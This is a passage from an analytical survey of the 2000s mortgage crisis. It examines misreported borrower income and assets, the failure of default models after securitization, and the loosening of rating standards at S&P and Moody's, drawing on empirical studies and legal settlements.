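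The payment records are more persuasive. Borrowers with higher incomes were less likely to fall behind on fully documented loans, but on low-documentation loans, those who stated higher incomes were more likely to fall behind. Jiang and colleagues split each stated income into the part their formula predicted and the excess. A higher predicted income was associated with fewer delinquencies, and a larger excess with more. For low-documentation loans from brokers, an increase of one standard deviation in the excess was associated with a rise of 1.4 percentage points in delinquency among loans on the same terms. When they included the effect of the larger loans that borrowers could get by stating a higher income, the rise was 4.0 points, about half the difference in delinquency between brokers' low-documentation and fully documented loans.

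If the excess were real income that the formula had failed to predict, it should have made borrowers safer. It did so slightly among fully documented loans. The opposite effect among low-documentation loans is hard to explain unless many of the unverified incomes were false. Bocian and Ernst, who commented on an early draft for the Center for Responsible Lending, wanted controls for metropolitan house prices and debt-to-income ratios. Those are fair requests for a study of what caused defaults, but leaving out either control would not obviously reverse the effect of income in only one group.

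Two other studies compared incomes on mortgage applications with incomes that people reported elsewhere. Blackburn and Vermilyea used the American Housing Survey, in which exaggerating would not help recent home buyers get a loan. The gap between the two sources was fairly stable from 1995 until around 2005 and 2006, when it widened by an amount consistent with applicants overstating their incomes by almost 20 percent on average.

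Mian and Sufi, in *Fraudulent Income Overstatement on Mortgage Applications During the Credit Expansion*, used tax data for 3,014 ZIP codes that held almost half of the country's mortgage debt. For each one they calculated

overstatement = growth in income on mortgage applications − growth in income on tax returns

between 2002 and 2005. The average was 2 percentage points a year. A positive figure doesn't prove fraud, because better-paid people may have been moving in. Adelino, Schoar and Severino had taken the application incomes at face value and concluded that lending had not shifted toward poorer buyers.

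Mian and Sufi tested whether richer people were moving in. ZIP codes with large overstatements of income had lower income growth the following year, and newcomers had no better credit scores than existing residents. From 2005 to 2012, wages grew 3 percentage points a year more slowly in a ZIP code near the top of the range of overstatement than in one near the bottom. These ZIP codes with large overstatements also had more low-documentation loans and more of the other kinds of misreporting that researchers had measured. According to Chicago Booth's *How fraud fueled the housing boom and increased poverty*, a summary of the work, income growth on applications and on tax returns moved together from 1991 to 2007, except between 2002 and 2005 in the market for loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac did not buy, where the two were unrelated.

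### The innocent explanation

Reported income can rise with house prices even if nobody lies. Foote and colleagues point out that a lender may record only as much income as it needs to approve the loan. Suppose a couple earns $6,000 a month in salary and $1,500 from a second job. For a cheap house, the lender documents only the salary. If prices rise and the couple needs a larger loan, the lender documents the second job as well. The reported income rises by 25 percent, though the couple's actual income hasn't changed.

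The geography fits this explanation. In California, Hawaii, Massachusetts, Nevada and New York, average incomes on mortgage applications in 2005 and 2006 were up to 30 percent higher than the incomes recent buyers reported in a Census survey. In 2000, and again in 2009 and 2010, the gap was no more than 10 percent. Foote and colleagues, who report this comparison by Avery and others, say it is unclear how much of the gap came from extra paperwork and how much from fraud.

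However, extra paperwork can raise the income on an application only up to the household's full income. If the survey figures were complete, honest applications could not exceed them by 30 percent. Survey answers may well understate income, but they would have had to understate it much more in 2005 than in 2000 to produce the change without either fraud or newly documented income. Honest documentation also doesn't explain why extra stated income was associated with more missed payments at the bank Jiang and colleagues studied. Fraud and honest documentation probably both contributed, with honest documentation accounting for more of the gap in the ZIP-code data than in the bank's low-documentation files.

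The effect of the false incomes on defaults is less certain. Blackburn and Vermilyea found that metropolitan areas with more overstatement had more delinquencies in 2008 and 2009, but the relationship disappeared when they accounted for other differences between the areas. An average for a whole metropolitan area can hide an effect visible in individual loans. Some lenders may also have known that applicants were exaggerating and allowed for it.

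### Round numbers, hidden mortgages and appraisals

Mortgage applicants can misreport their assets as well as their income. *Borrower Misreporting and Loan Performance* (Garmaise, 2015) examined the personal assets that applicants reported. True savings should not cluster just above round numbers, so if many more applicants report $101,000 than $99,000, some have probably exaggerated. Garmaise found such clusters, and borrowers just above a round number were almost 25 percentage points more likely to become delinquent, in a sample where the average rate was 20 percent. When nobody had verified the assets, the difference was more than 40 points. Honest rounding could also produce a cluster, but it should not produce such a large difference in delinquency. As with the income estimates, the pattern shows that a group contains false reports but not which borrowers made them.

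Researchers can detect some false entries by checking individual loans against other records. Griffin and Maturana (2016), in *Who Facilitated Misreporting in Securitized Loans?*, looked for three kinds in privately securitized loans: a second mortgage missing from the file, an investor posing as someone who would live in the house, and an inflated appraisal. If a buyer pays for a $200,000 house with a $160,000 first mortgage and a hidden $40,000 second mortgage, the file shows a loan-to-value ratio of 80 percent and a buyer with money at stake, when she has put in nothing.

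About 48 percent of the loans had at least one of the three signs, and these loans were 51 percent more likely to become delinquent. In two-thirds of the cases with an unreported second mortgage, the same lender had made both loans. That lender had the missing information in its own records, so the borrower can hardly have deceived it.

Misreporting was about as common in fully documented loans as in low-documentation ones. Pay slips and bank statements prove income and savings, but they don't show what a house is worth or whether the buyer will live in it. Restoring full documentation would therefore have made the debt limit effective again, but not the loan-to-value limit. The University of Texas at Austin's *Lending Fraud Could Wreck Economy Again* (2020) reports that the appraisal exactly matched the loan in 45 percent of securitized loans. Industry guidelines warned against fitting appraisals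 to loan amounts, but appraisers depended on lenders for work.

Estimates of how common misreporting was depend on what researchers count. *Asset Quality Misrepresentation by Financial Intermediaries* (Piskorski, Seru and Witkin, 2015) found false information about the borrower's equity in 7 to 14 percent of the loans it studied, and those loans defaulted at a rate 70 percent higher than similar loans. Griffin and Maturana's figure of 48 percent is higher partly because they also counted appraisals that looked too high compared with a separate estimate of the home's value, and such estimates can be wrong. Elul, Payne and Tilson found that borrowers who had misreported whether they would live in the home accounted for nearly a sixth of the loans in default at the end of 2008.

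Researchers also disagree about where the false entries came from. Piskorski and colleagues place them late in the chain, when firms sold the loans to investors. In *Misreporting of second liens in portfolio mortgages and privately securitized mortgages*, Yavas and Zhu (2024) studied loans that lenders had kept and found that more than 40 percent of the second mortgages were underreported. Low-documentation loans that lenders sold had a misreporting rate 47 percent lower than that of similar loans they kept. If false entries were mainly a way to sell bad loans to investors, the sold loans should have had the higher rate. Carelessness or dishonesty when the loans were made seems to have affected both sold and kept loans.

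Some lenders had evidence of fraud and made the loans anyway. Darcy Parmer, a former fraud analyst at Wells Fargo, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that the bank funded at least half of the loans she flagged, over her objections. Ed Parker, who ran mortgage fraud investigations at the subprime lender Ameriquest, said fraudulent loans were very common there.

### Why a default model stopped working

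A default model can also fail when every entry in the file is true. *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015) traces such a failure to a change in the information lenders collected. The paper distinguishes hard information, such as a credit score, which a lender can pass on in a data file, from soft information, such as a loan officer's impression that an applicant's job is at risk, which a buyer of the loan can't verify. Its argument starts from the same incentive as the study of the 620 cut-off: a lender that sells its loans has little reason to collect soft information.

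In a hypothetical pool of 100 applicants with the same credit score and loan-to-value ratio, 20 would default. In 1998 a loan officer interviews all of them, spots 15 of the 20 and turns them down. Of the 85 people who get loans, 5 default, a rate of 5.9 percent. A model fitted to these loans predicts a 5.9 percent default rate for such applicants. By 2005 the lender sells its loans and has stopped the interviews. In an identical pool, all 100 applicants get loans and 20 default. The model still predicts 5.9 percent because its inputs are the same and it was fitted only to applicants whom a loan officer had approved.

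Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009), an earlier version of the paper, gives the figures for securitized subprime loans. The share of new subprime loans that lenders securitized rose from about 30 percent in 1997 to almost 85 percent in 2006. To see whether lenders had stopped using soft information, the researchers estimated, for each year,

interest rate = α + β₁ × credit score + β₂ × loan-to-value ratio.

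The two ratios and scores in the file explained about 3 percent of the variation in interest rates in 1997 and almost 50 percent in 2006. Loan officers had largely stopped using other information to set rates. More accurate credit scores could have had the same effect on interest rates, but they should also have improved default models.

The researchers then tested how well a model built at the end of 2000 would have predicted which later loans would default within about two years. They fitted the model to loans from 1997 to 2000, using credit score, loan-to-value ratio, interest rate and loan type, with separate estimates for low-documentation loans. It predicted that about 6.1 percent of the loans made in 2004 would default, but 13.9 percent did. The shortfall grew to 14.7 percentage points for 2005 loans and 25.5 points for 2006 loans.

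Falling house prices can't explain the shortfall for loans made in 2004 or earlier, because national prices did not fall below their level of two years before until August 2007. For later loans, Rajan and colleagues refitted the model each year on all the loans made up to then, and gave it the actual change in state house prices over the two years after each loan, which no forecaster could have known. The table shows the average shortfall in percentage points.

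| Model | Loans made in 2005 | Loans made in 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted once, to loans from 1997–2000 | 14.7 | 25.5 |
| Refitted each year | 8.3 | 15.1 |
| Refitted, with later house prices included | 4.9 | 6.1 |

Using newer data and actual later house prices reduced the error, but a sizable error remained. State average prices can miss steep falls in particular neighborhoods, so falling prices may still explain some of the remaining error.

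Other results also suggest that the errors came from missing soft information. They were largest for borrowers with low scores and small down payments, the people a loan officer could have learned the most about. From 2003 onward, they were larger for low-documentation loans than for other loans, and low-documentation loans rose from about 25 percent of the sample's loans in 1997 to 45 percent in 2006. A model fitted to low-documentation loans from the late 1990s had an average error close to zero when used to predict defaults on loans from 1999 and 2000, before most of the growth in securitization.

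Cheaper funding could also have led lenders to accept riskier borrowers knowingly. Interest rates among borrowers with the same score should then have spread out, as the riskier ones paid more, but the rates bunched together. The lack of data on how much each lender securitized is a harder problem. The researchers had only the market-wide trend, and much else changed over the same years. Hidden second mortgages and inflated appraisals would also have made loan-to-value ratios look safer than they were. The errors don't reveal how much of the failure came from lenders knowing less and how much from false files.

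Economists explain this kind of breakdown with the Lucas critique, Robert Lucas's argument that a relationship estimated from past behavior may not hold after a change in the rules that people respond to. The scoring models contributed to the change here, because investors trusted them enough to buy loans on hard information alone, and lenders then had no reason to collect the rest. This form of model drift is harder to fix than old data, because each refitted model describes how lenders behaved before they adjusted to it. In November 2007, after the subprime market had collapsed, Standard & Poor's raised its model's predicted defaults for no-documentation loans by about 60 percent.

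### Scoring an application until it passes

Loan officers can also defeat a scoring system by resubmitting a loan with different figures until it passes. An internal memo at JPMorgan Chase, which Blackburn and Vermilyea quote from *The Oregonian*, advised staff on getting the bank's software to approve loans with stated income and assets. If the software rejected a loan, they should resubmit it with a slightly higher income ("Inch it up $500"). A memo from one bank can't show how common this was, but the software made it easy, since after each rejection the officer knew to try a higher number.

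Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2020), in *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates*, studied almost a quarter of a million retail loan applications and found that loan officers manipulated the ratings. The ratings used only hard information, which in theory left the officers no discretion, but the officers' pay depended on the volume of loans they made. In an earlier version of the study, Berg and colleagues describe how officers entered an application several times until it cleared the cut-off. When the cut-off changed, the pattern of repeated entries moved with it, which is good evidence that officers were trying to clear the cut-off and not just correcting typing errors.

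Repeated attempts loosen a limit even if every entry is defensible. Suppose an applicant's irregular income can be read in several reasonable ways, and each reading has a 30 percent chance of passing. With three independent attempts, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 percent. An issuer gets the same effect by shopping among honest rating agencies, except that here the shopping happens inside one firm and only the last entry needs to stay in the file.

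Loans whose applications took more attempts were more likely to default. A lender could therefore use the number of attempts as a warning sign, but only if it logged each attempt instead of saving just the final version. Volume-based pay was enough to produce the manipulation, so a lender's limits can erode this way even without a rival with looser limits.

### Brokers who could go elsewhere

The bank that Jiang and colleagues studied offers a limited test of whether loans were worse when intermediaries could take applications to other lenders. Some of its loans came from correspondents, firms with long-term and nearly exclusive ties to the bank. Most came from brokers, who sent applications to several lenders and earned commissions. The table compares delinquency on broker and correspondent loans with delinquency on loans the bank made itself, and shows how much of the difference remains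 after accounting for everything the bank recorded about the loan and the borrower.

| | Extra delinquency (percentage points) | Part that the bank's records don't explain |
|---|---|---|
| Correspondents, full documentation | 5.6 | 0.6 |
| Correspondents, low documentation | 11.3 | 0.4 |
| Brokers, full documentation | 11.2 | 2.8 |
| Brokers, low documentation | 14.2 | 3.5 |

Most of the extra risk in loans from outside firms was visible in the files, so the bank knew it was approving weaker borrowers. Only the brokers' loans were also clearly worse in ways the files did not show. This fits the idea that a lender who asked a broker awkward questions could lose the loan to one who didn't. But correspondents had a relationship with the bank to protect, which could also explain the difference, and Jiang and colleagues did not measure how many other lenders each broker dealt with.

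Low-documentation loans had delinquency rates roughly 5 to 11 percentage points higher than fully documented loans from the same source, and the information in the bank's records accounted for almost none of the difference. Yet among fixed-rate loans, the bank charged low-documentation borrowers only 0.24 percentage points more interest, about $46 a month on a typical loan, and charged almost nothing extra for loans from outside firms. It sold more than 85 percent of its loans, so the buyers bore most of the risk from this underpricing. Jiang and colleagues add that the danger was hard to see at the time because, until 2007, low-documentation borrowers did not fall behind much more often than borrowers with documented loans. A manager could not have used the bank's own results from those years to prove that checking incomes was worth the cost.

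## Rating agencies: internal records and recomputed ratings

In the 2000s, investment banks passed loan data, with its false incomes and missing second mortgages, to the rating agencies, which decided how much of each pool could carry a AAA grade. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) dominated this business, and both began mass downgrades in July 2007. Their emails and legal settlements contain evidence of why their standards slipped. Economists have measured the slippage by comparing the published ratings with the results of the agencies' own models.

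### From loan data to credit enhancement

For each loan, a mortgage model uses the credit score, the loan-to-value ratio and other features to estimate the chance of default and the share of the loan that investors would lose in a foreclosure. Multiplying the two gives the expected loss. For example, if a foreclosure costs $20,000, investors lose nothing on a $180,000 loan for a $200,000 house that has gained 10 percent in value, because the sale brings in $200,000 after costs. If the house has instead lost 20 percent, they get $140,000 and lose $40,000, or 22 percent of the loan. If 12 percent of a pool of such loans default after that fall in prices, the pool loses about 2.7 percent. The enhancement for a AAA grade must cover much worse conditions than the agency expects, so the agency also has to decide how far prices might fall.

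Falling prices hurt many borrowers at once, which limits how much protection a larger pool provides. Benmelech and Dlugosz, in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, set out the mathematics. For a pool of n loans with an average default probability of p,

variance of the default rate = p(1 − p)/n + V × (n − 1)/n,

where V is how much the default probability itself varies with the state of the economy. The first term shrinks as the pool grows, but the second does not. Suppose that 5 percent of borrowers default in nine economies out of ten and 30 percent in the tenth, for an average of 7.5 percent. If 10,000 loans defaulted independently at that average rate, the standard deviation of the pool's default rate would be only 0.26 percentage points, and a rate of even 9 percent would be almost impossible. The true standard deviation is 7.5 points, and there is one chance in ten that 30 percent of the loans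 default.

Correlation matters even more for collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), which pool slices of other securities. Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2012), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, describe how each agency handled it. Moody's replaced the real pool with a smaller number of imaginary assets that defaulted independently. It called this number the diversity score, D. The chance of exactly j defaults is then

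P(j) = D!/(j!(D − j)!) × p^j × (1 − p)^(D − j).

Moody's calculated what a slice would lose at each number of defaults, weighted the losses by these chances, and looked up the resulting expected loss in a table of grades. The simpler example below uses only the chance that a slice loses anything. Each asset has a 10 percent chance of default, and investors recover nothing from assets that default.

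| Diversity score | Average loss on the pool | Chance that losses exceed 30% | Enhancement that keeps this chance below 0.25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 0.24% | 30% |
| 10 | 10% | 1.3% | 40% |
| 5 | 10% | 8.1% | 60% |

S&P used a simulation known as a Gaussian copula. In its simplest form, each asset's value is

√ρ × shared shock + √(1 − ρ) × the asset's own shock,

where ρ is the correlation, and the asset defaults if its value falls below a cut-off. From thousands of simulations, S&P found the default rate that the pool would exceed only with the small probability allowed for a given grade. It then calculated the highest default rate at which the slice would still receive full payment. The slice earned the grade if the second figure was higher.

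The result depends heavily on the correlation ρ. In a large pool whose assets each have a 5 percent chance of default, 41 percent of them default in the worst scenario in a hundred if ρ is 0.4, and about 84 percent do if ρ is 0.8. Richard Gugliada, who had run S&P's CDO group, told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations for its 2011 report, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, that S&P had set the correlation between mortgage securities at 40 out of 100, and that the crisis showed it should have been closer to 80 or 90.

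### Data from a different market

Both agencies fitted their models mostly to older and safer loans. According to one S&P email, the data came from a time when loans for more than the value of the house were rare. A former Moody's manager compared this to forecasting Hawaii's weather from a century of observations in Antarctica. Until December 2006, Moody's did not use its mortgage model for subprime pools. Its analysts instead compared each new pool with subprime pools they had already rated, so errors in the old ratings could carry over to the new ones.

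Some of this was avoidable. Moody's generally bought no new loan data for its mortgage model between 2002 and 2006. S&P did buy data, on about 640,000 loans in 2002 and another 2.9 million in 2005. It told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that the 2002 data implied fewer defaults on adjustable-rate loans than on fixed-rate ones, and that its staff found this result implausible and left it out of the model. Frank Raiter, who ran S&P's mortgage ratings until 2005, blamed a lack of resources. He said analysts had developed better ways to predict defaults, but managers would not pay to use them because S&P already rated at least 92 percent of mortgage deals and a better model would not bring in more revenue.

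If Raiter is right, S&P neglected its model because its position was secure, which is nearly the opposite of erosion under competitive pressure. Competition could also push an agency to improve its data. In 2000, a Moody's managing director wrote that the most convincing argument for buying more data was that S&P advertised the size of its database.

### Postponed updates at S&P

Other S&P records support the competition explanation more directly. In March 2005, S&P analyst Frank Parisi wrote that version 6.0 of LEVELS, S&P's mortgage model, could have come out months earlier if staff did not have to "massage the sub-prime and Alt-A numbers to preserve market share". About a year before, Raiter had asked colleagues whether S&P might "reject or stifle 'superior analytics' for market considerations", according to a government complaint reported by Insurance Journal (2013).

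Parisi's email is good evidence that S&P held back a better model for commercial reasons, but it doesn't show that the new version would have shrunk the AAA slices. In a longer extract, included in the hearing exhibits for the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2010), Parisi writes that tests had shown a need for more protection beneath subprime slices rated B and BB, and beneath Alt-A slices rated B, BB and BBB. These lower grades still mattered, because a lenient BBB grade on a mortgage security could lead to a lenient AAA grade on a CDO.

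S&P made larger changes in July 2006, when it began to require 40 percent more protection for investment-grade subprime slices. A slice that had needed 20 percent protection now needed 28 percent. But S&P did not apply the new standard to the subprime securities it had already rated, and Moody's did not retest its old ratings either. Two securities backed by similar loans could have the same grade but very different protection.

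Both agencies told the subcommittee that borrowers' actual payments were a better guide to old securities than a revised model. Payment history is a reasonable guide for loans with a long record, but many of these loans were less than a year old. In an October 2005 email, an S&P manager gave different reasons for not re-rating the old securities: too few staff, missing models, and concern about how much mass rating changes would disrupt the market. Several S&P managers and analysts confirmed these reasons in interviews with the subcommittee.

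### Deals lost over stricter criteria

In May 2004, S&P lost a large mortgage deal arranged by the Japanese bank Mizuho because S&P required at least 10 percent more protection than Moody's. The employee who reported the loss wrote that S&P needed to "address this now" for the sake of future deals. That August, an S&P employee emailed to propose a meeting about adjusting the criteria for CDOs of real estate assets because of an "ongoing threat of losing deals". In 2006, a UBS banker warned S&P that its stricter treatment of hidden second mortgages would "kill" the agency's residential business and might push UBS to use only Moody's and Fitch, the third large agency.

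Moody's had the same complaint about its rivals. In 2003 Brian Clarkson, then a senior manager at Moody's, wrote that the company's share of commercial mortgage securities had fallen from 84 to 75 percent, mainly because a competitor had eased its standards. Raymond McDaniel, the chief executive, later said that Fitch and S&P "went nuts" over the lower-rated slices in 2004 and 2005.

In October 2007, Moody's chief credit officer wrote a memo on how rating agencies compete. He concluded that quality was a weaker way to win business than price or service. McDaniel presented the same analysis to the board that month and warned that in some sectors the market "actually penalizes quality", because issuers hired the agency that required the least credit enhancement. Economic models of ratings describe a similar mechanism. Both men wrote after the downgrades had begun, so their accounts are better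 evidence of how they explained the failure than of what they thought in 2005.

Agencies also loosened their standards by making exceptions. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that analysts repeatedly waived a rule for just one deal, and bankers then cited the waiver as a precedent. In August 2006, a Morgan Stanley banker asked S&P to let him choose between the old and new models for a period, as it had during an earlier change. The S&P manager objected, but he also reminded the banker how often he had accommodated him on difficult deals.

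Analysts had little time to argue. In 1999, the group at Moody's that rated CDOs had seven lawyers for 40 to 60 deals, or about six to nine deals each. By 2006, it had about 12 lawyers for more than 600 deals, or more than 50 each.

It can be hard to tell whether a rating agency corrected an error or gave in to an issuer, as with the CDO Vertical ABS CDO 2007-1. In April 2007 one of its slices failed S&P's cash-flow test by a hundredth of a percentage point. An analyst wrote that a colleague had tried many ways to make it pass. The next day the analysts found a mistake that had made the test too strict, and the slice passed. The mistake may have been real, but an agency that searches for errors only when a deal fails will correct the ones that hurt the issuer and miss the ones that help it, so its ratings will be too high on average even if every correction is right. One S&P director had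 already predicted that such deals were "likely not to perform". S&P gave the top three slices AAA ratings, and by January 2010 it had cut all three to D, the grade for securities in default.

### What S&P and Moody's acknowledged

S&P paid $1.375 billion in 2015 to settle lawsuits by the federal government, 19 states and the District of Columbia. It did not admit wrongdoing, according to ThinkAdvisor (2015), but it agreed to the Justice Department's *Statement of Facts*, which covers the update of its CDO model. In 2004, the head of the CDO group set commercial goals for the new version. It was to have little effect on ratings below investment grade, and to raise investment-grade ratings by two or three notches (AA to AA-minus is one notch) to improve S&P's market share. He resisted a senior analyst's proposed changes because he believed they would lose S&P business.

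S&P never adopted his table of default rates, so the model did not simply reflect his goals. But in July 2005, shortly before the planned release of the new version, one investment bank told S&P that the old version gave better ratings than Moody's or Fitch on certain pools of lower-rated assets, and that S&P would lose this advantage. The manager in charge then reported that the release had been "toned down and slowed down".

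The acknowledged facts also cover downgrades. In February 2007, the staff who monitored existing ratings recommended a public warning on the lower slices of about 30 mortgage deals. A committee that included staff who rated new deals cut the list to 18 slices across 11 deals. The head of the monitoring group wrote that she was "fine" with the result, but several colleagues recalled that she regularly complained that executives blocked downgrades to protect the business. Until July 10, S&P kept rating CDOs backed by subprime securities without allowing for the downgrades its own analysts expected. S&P rated Vertical during this period.

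Moody's reached a similar settlement, for nearly $864 million, in 2017. According to the Justice Department, Moody's acknowledged that from 2001 its mortgage group had used an internal tool designed to reproduce an earlier model's ratings. For slices below AAA, the tool did not calculate expected loss, although Moody's told the public that its ratings were mainly about expected loss. In October 2007, a senior manager wrote that a first check had found the ratings four notches off. A tool that copies old ratings is an extreme case of model drift because it does not respond to changes in how loans perform.

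Moody's also acknowledged that in 2004 it began rating some AAA CDO slices by a more lenient standard than its published one. It extended the practice to all AAA CDO slices in 2005 and to all AAA securities of this general type in 2006. Many issuers knew, but Moody's did not tell the wider market. This fits the definition of erosion closely, since Moody's loosened the standard it applied without changing the one it published. The motive is less clear. According to the full statement published by the Justice Department, Moody's gave its managing directors targets for both market share and ratings quality and left them to manage the tension, but that doesn't prove that a particular lost deal led to the looser standard. Moody's (2017) stressed that the agreement contained no finding that it had broken the law.

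These facts are stronger evidence than the emails, because each company had lawyers, a chance to object and a reason to keep damaging statements out. They establish that commercial concerns affected the timing of updates and warnings at S&P, but we can't tell from them how different the ratings would have been without those concerns.

### Managers who defended the ratings

Former employees of Moody's disagree about how much market share mattered. Eric Kolchinsky, who managed the group that rated subprime CDOs, testified that managers understood they could lose their jobs if they lost market share. Richard Michalek, an analyst, said that after banks complained that he made too many comments on their documents, Clarkson asked him why he should not be fired.

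Gary Witt, another former managing director of the CDO group, gave a more favorable account. He told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that he had not felt Moody's was getting these ratings wrong, but he complained that the company spent far too little on getting them right. He had worked nights and weekends on a better treatment of correlation, and Moody's adopted part of it in June 2005. Witt agreed that underwriters threatened to drop an agency to get their way. His account implies that analysts could believe in a rating that later failed.

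Managers still at the agencies also denied giving way to pressure. Yuri Yoshizawa, who ran the Moody's group that rated CDOs, said she took analysts off some banks' deals to protect the analysts from abuse, not to please the banks. Thomas Warrack of S&P told The Wall Street Journal in 2007 that the agency discussed its criteria with underwriters but did not negotiate them. *Testimony of Raymond W. McDaniel* (McDaniel and Yoshizawa, 2010) defends Moody's on the grounds that few people had foreseen how severe the housing collapse would be.

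The emails can't settle this disagreement. Securities regulators had examined more than two million of them by 2008, and only a few were embarrassing. A rating that an analyst changed to please a client would look the same in most files as one the analyst believed, so researchers needed to test the ratings directly.

### Model output against the AAA slice

Griffin and Tang's *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (2012) uses a sample of 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007. It compares the share of each CDO that a leading agency's model allowed to be rated AAA with the share the agency actually rated AAA, and calls the difference an adjustment. If the model allows AAA ratings on 65 percent of a $500 million CDO and the agency grants them on 77 percent, the adjustment is 12 percentage points, or $60 million.

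*Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2009 draft) provides the most detailed figures. The agency adjusted the AAA slice upward in 84 percent of cases, and the average adjustment added 12.1 percentage points. The table gives the figures for the fifths of CDOs with the smallest and largest AAA slices according to the model.

| CDOs | AAA share from the model | Adjustment | AAA share granted |
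|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest model-implied AAA share | 42.6% | 26.8 points | 69.4% |
| Largest model-implied AAA share | About 85% | About zero | 85.3% |

The deals with the lowest model outputs received the largest upward adjustments. Measurement error could explain part of this pattern, because underestimating a deal's model output would inflate the calculated adjustment by the same amount. But random errors of this kind would not make 84 percent of the adjustments positive.

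Griffin and Tang found that manager experience, insurance and other protections did not explain the upward adjustments. Any of these could have justified an adjustment, as could the cash-flow analysis that S&P used alongside its simulation. CDOs with larger adjustments also suffered worse downgrades through July 2009. If analysts had been adding useful information, these deals should have done at least as well as the others.

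The agency also departed from its own definition of AAA. Among AAA CDOs completed between January 1997 and March 2007, only 1.4 percent met its stated default standard for the grade, while more than nine in ten met only the standard for AA. The looser standard added 2.7 percentage points to the average AAA slice, far less than the adjustments did. Griffin and Tang estimate that without the adjustments and the looser standard, the AAA slices would on average have been rated BBB.

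Griffin and Tang also compared the assumptions of an agency's rating staff, who dealt with new business, with those of the staff who monitored the deals afterward (*Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?*, 2011). The rating staff made more favorable assumptions, and the deals that benefited were more likely to be downgraded. Old data can't easily explain this gap, because both departments were in the same agency and looking at the same CDOs.

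### Shopping or catering

Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013) collected both agencies' assumptions for 716 CDOs to find out whether rivals influenced the adjustments. For the same deal, the agencies' default probabilities differed by an average of 30.3 percent and their default correlations by 57.2 percent. These assumptions produced AAA slices that differed in size by 10.5 percent when run through a common model. Yet the two agencies usually granted the same AAA slice.

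Moody's and S&P reached agreement partly by adjusting their models' results. When Moody's model allowed 10 percent more AAA than S&P's, S&P adjusted its own result upward by 7 percent. When S&P's assumptions were more lenient by the same amount, Moody's adjusted upward by 3.5 percent. In a draft from the previous year, which used a slightly different comparison, S&P's response was 4 percent, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The agencies did not discuss deals with each other, but a banker could tell one agency what the other would accept.

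Movement toward a more lenient rival looks like catering, but some of it could be a careful agency learning from the rival's opinion. The 2013 paper accepts that S&P's behavior partly fits this explanation. Revisions based on good information should have made the ratings more accurate, but larger adjustments at either agency predicted more downgrades. The agency that first saw more risk in a deal also later downgraded it further, which suggests that its original assessment was the better one.

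The second test compared deals rated by both Moody's and S&P with deals rated by only one of them. If issuers were shopping among honest agencies, the deals that satisfied both should have been safer. In a wider sample of 2,790 CDOs, the AAA slices rated by both agencies did worse than those rated by one. Investors had accepted lower yields on the slices with two ratings, apparently because they trusted the second opinion.

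Benmelech and Dlugosz found the reverse in a different sample of 30,499 securities, mostly mortgage-related, that 534 CDOs held as collateral. The unadjusted downgrade rate was lower for securities with one rating (12.8 percent) than for those with two (16.2 percent) or three (21.8 percent). After they controlled for the type of security and when it was issued, securities with one rating were about 6 percentage points more likely to be downgraded. For AAA securities, the difference was as much as 13.8 points. This fits ratings shopping, since an issuer that could get only one good rating would publish only that one.

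Both results may be right. Benmelech and Dlugosz looked at the securities inside CDOs and counted downgrades only up to January 2008, before most of the later waves, while Griffin and colleagues looked at the CDOs themselves over a longer period. Shopping for a single rating can't have caused most of the failures in either market. Only 6 percent of Benmelech and Dlugosz's securities had one rating, and more than 80 percent had two or three. An issuer could still get easier terms from two agencies at once by threatening to drop one, which would be catering.

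The clearest case of ratings shopping involves CDOs of corporate debt. S&P's model set the correlation between companies in different industries to zero, which let issuers reach their target ratings with less protection against losses. In December 2005, after updating its criteria, S&P put slices of 18 CDOs on watch for possible rating changes. Fourteen of the 18 had ratings only from S&P.

### Standards for ordinary mortgage securities

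Most of these tests concern CDOs. For securities backed directly by home loans, Griffin and colleagues report that Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Vickery (2010) found that rating standards declined from 2005 to 2007 and that the agencies had failed to use simple information about the loans.

Moody's, however, told the Senate Banking Committee that its loss forecasts and required protection for subprime pools had risen by about 30 percent between 2003 and 2006. Both claims can be true. If the expected loss on a typical pool rises from 5 to 8 percent and the agency raises the protection it requires from 20 to 26 percent, protection is up by 30 percent but has fallen from 4 times the expected loss to 3.25 times. The agency could truthfully report that it had raised its requirements even though its AAA standard had weakened.

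A decline in standards is not enough to show that competition caused it. An agency without rivals could also have required too little protection if its model used old data or the loan files contained false entries.

### How much was honest error?

A rough calculation separates the effect of the adjustments from that of the models' failures. About $641 billion of CDOs issued in the run-up to the crisis stood to lose about $420 billion, or roughly 66 percent. The table applies that loss rate to a hypothetical $100 million CDO. It assumes that the model allowed a AAA slice of $65 million and that the agency added Griffin and Tang's average adjustment.

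| | AAA slice | Enhancement | Loss on the AAA slice | Share of the slice lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model followed exactly | $65.0 million | $35.0 million | $31.0 million | 48% |
| With the average adjustment | $77.1 million | $22.9 million | $43.1 million | 56% |

The slice would have escaped losses only if it had been $34 million or less. It was $43.1 million too large, and the adjustment accounts for $12.1 million of that excess, or 28 percent. An agency that had followed its model exactly would still have given AAA ratings to securities that lost almost half their value. The 28 percent is only an illustration, because the average adjustment comes from CDOs of all kinds, while the loss figure covers the disastrous ones built mainly from mortgages. Still, the adjustments would have to be several times larger to account for most of the failure.

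Some of the other 72 percent, which Griffin and Tang treat as the model's own output, may have started as a business decision. S&P's managers wanted a CDO model that would protect market share, and S&P slowed the release of a new version after a bank objected. Nobody has recomputed the ratings with the model S&P would have built if it had ignored its clients.

Much of the error was probably honest, though. Gugliada estimated only after the crash that the right correlation was at least double the figure S&P had used, and that error was large enough to overwhelm the adjustments. Other mistakes look like ordinary carelessness. One version of S&P's CDO model assigned two companies in the same region a correlation of 5 percent if they belonged to different local industries and zero if they belonged to the same one. When an outside investor pointed this out in March 2006, S&P staff already knew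 and had decided to leave it until the next update.

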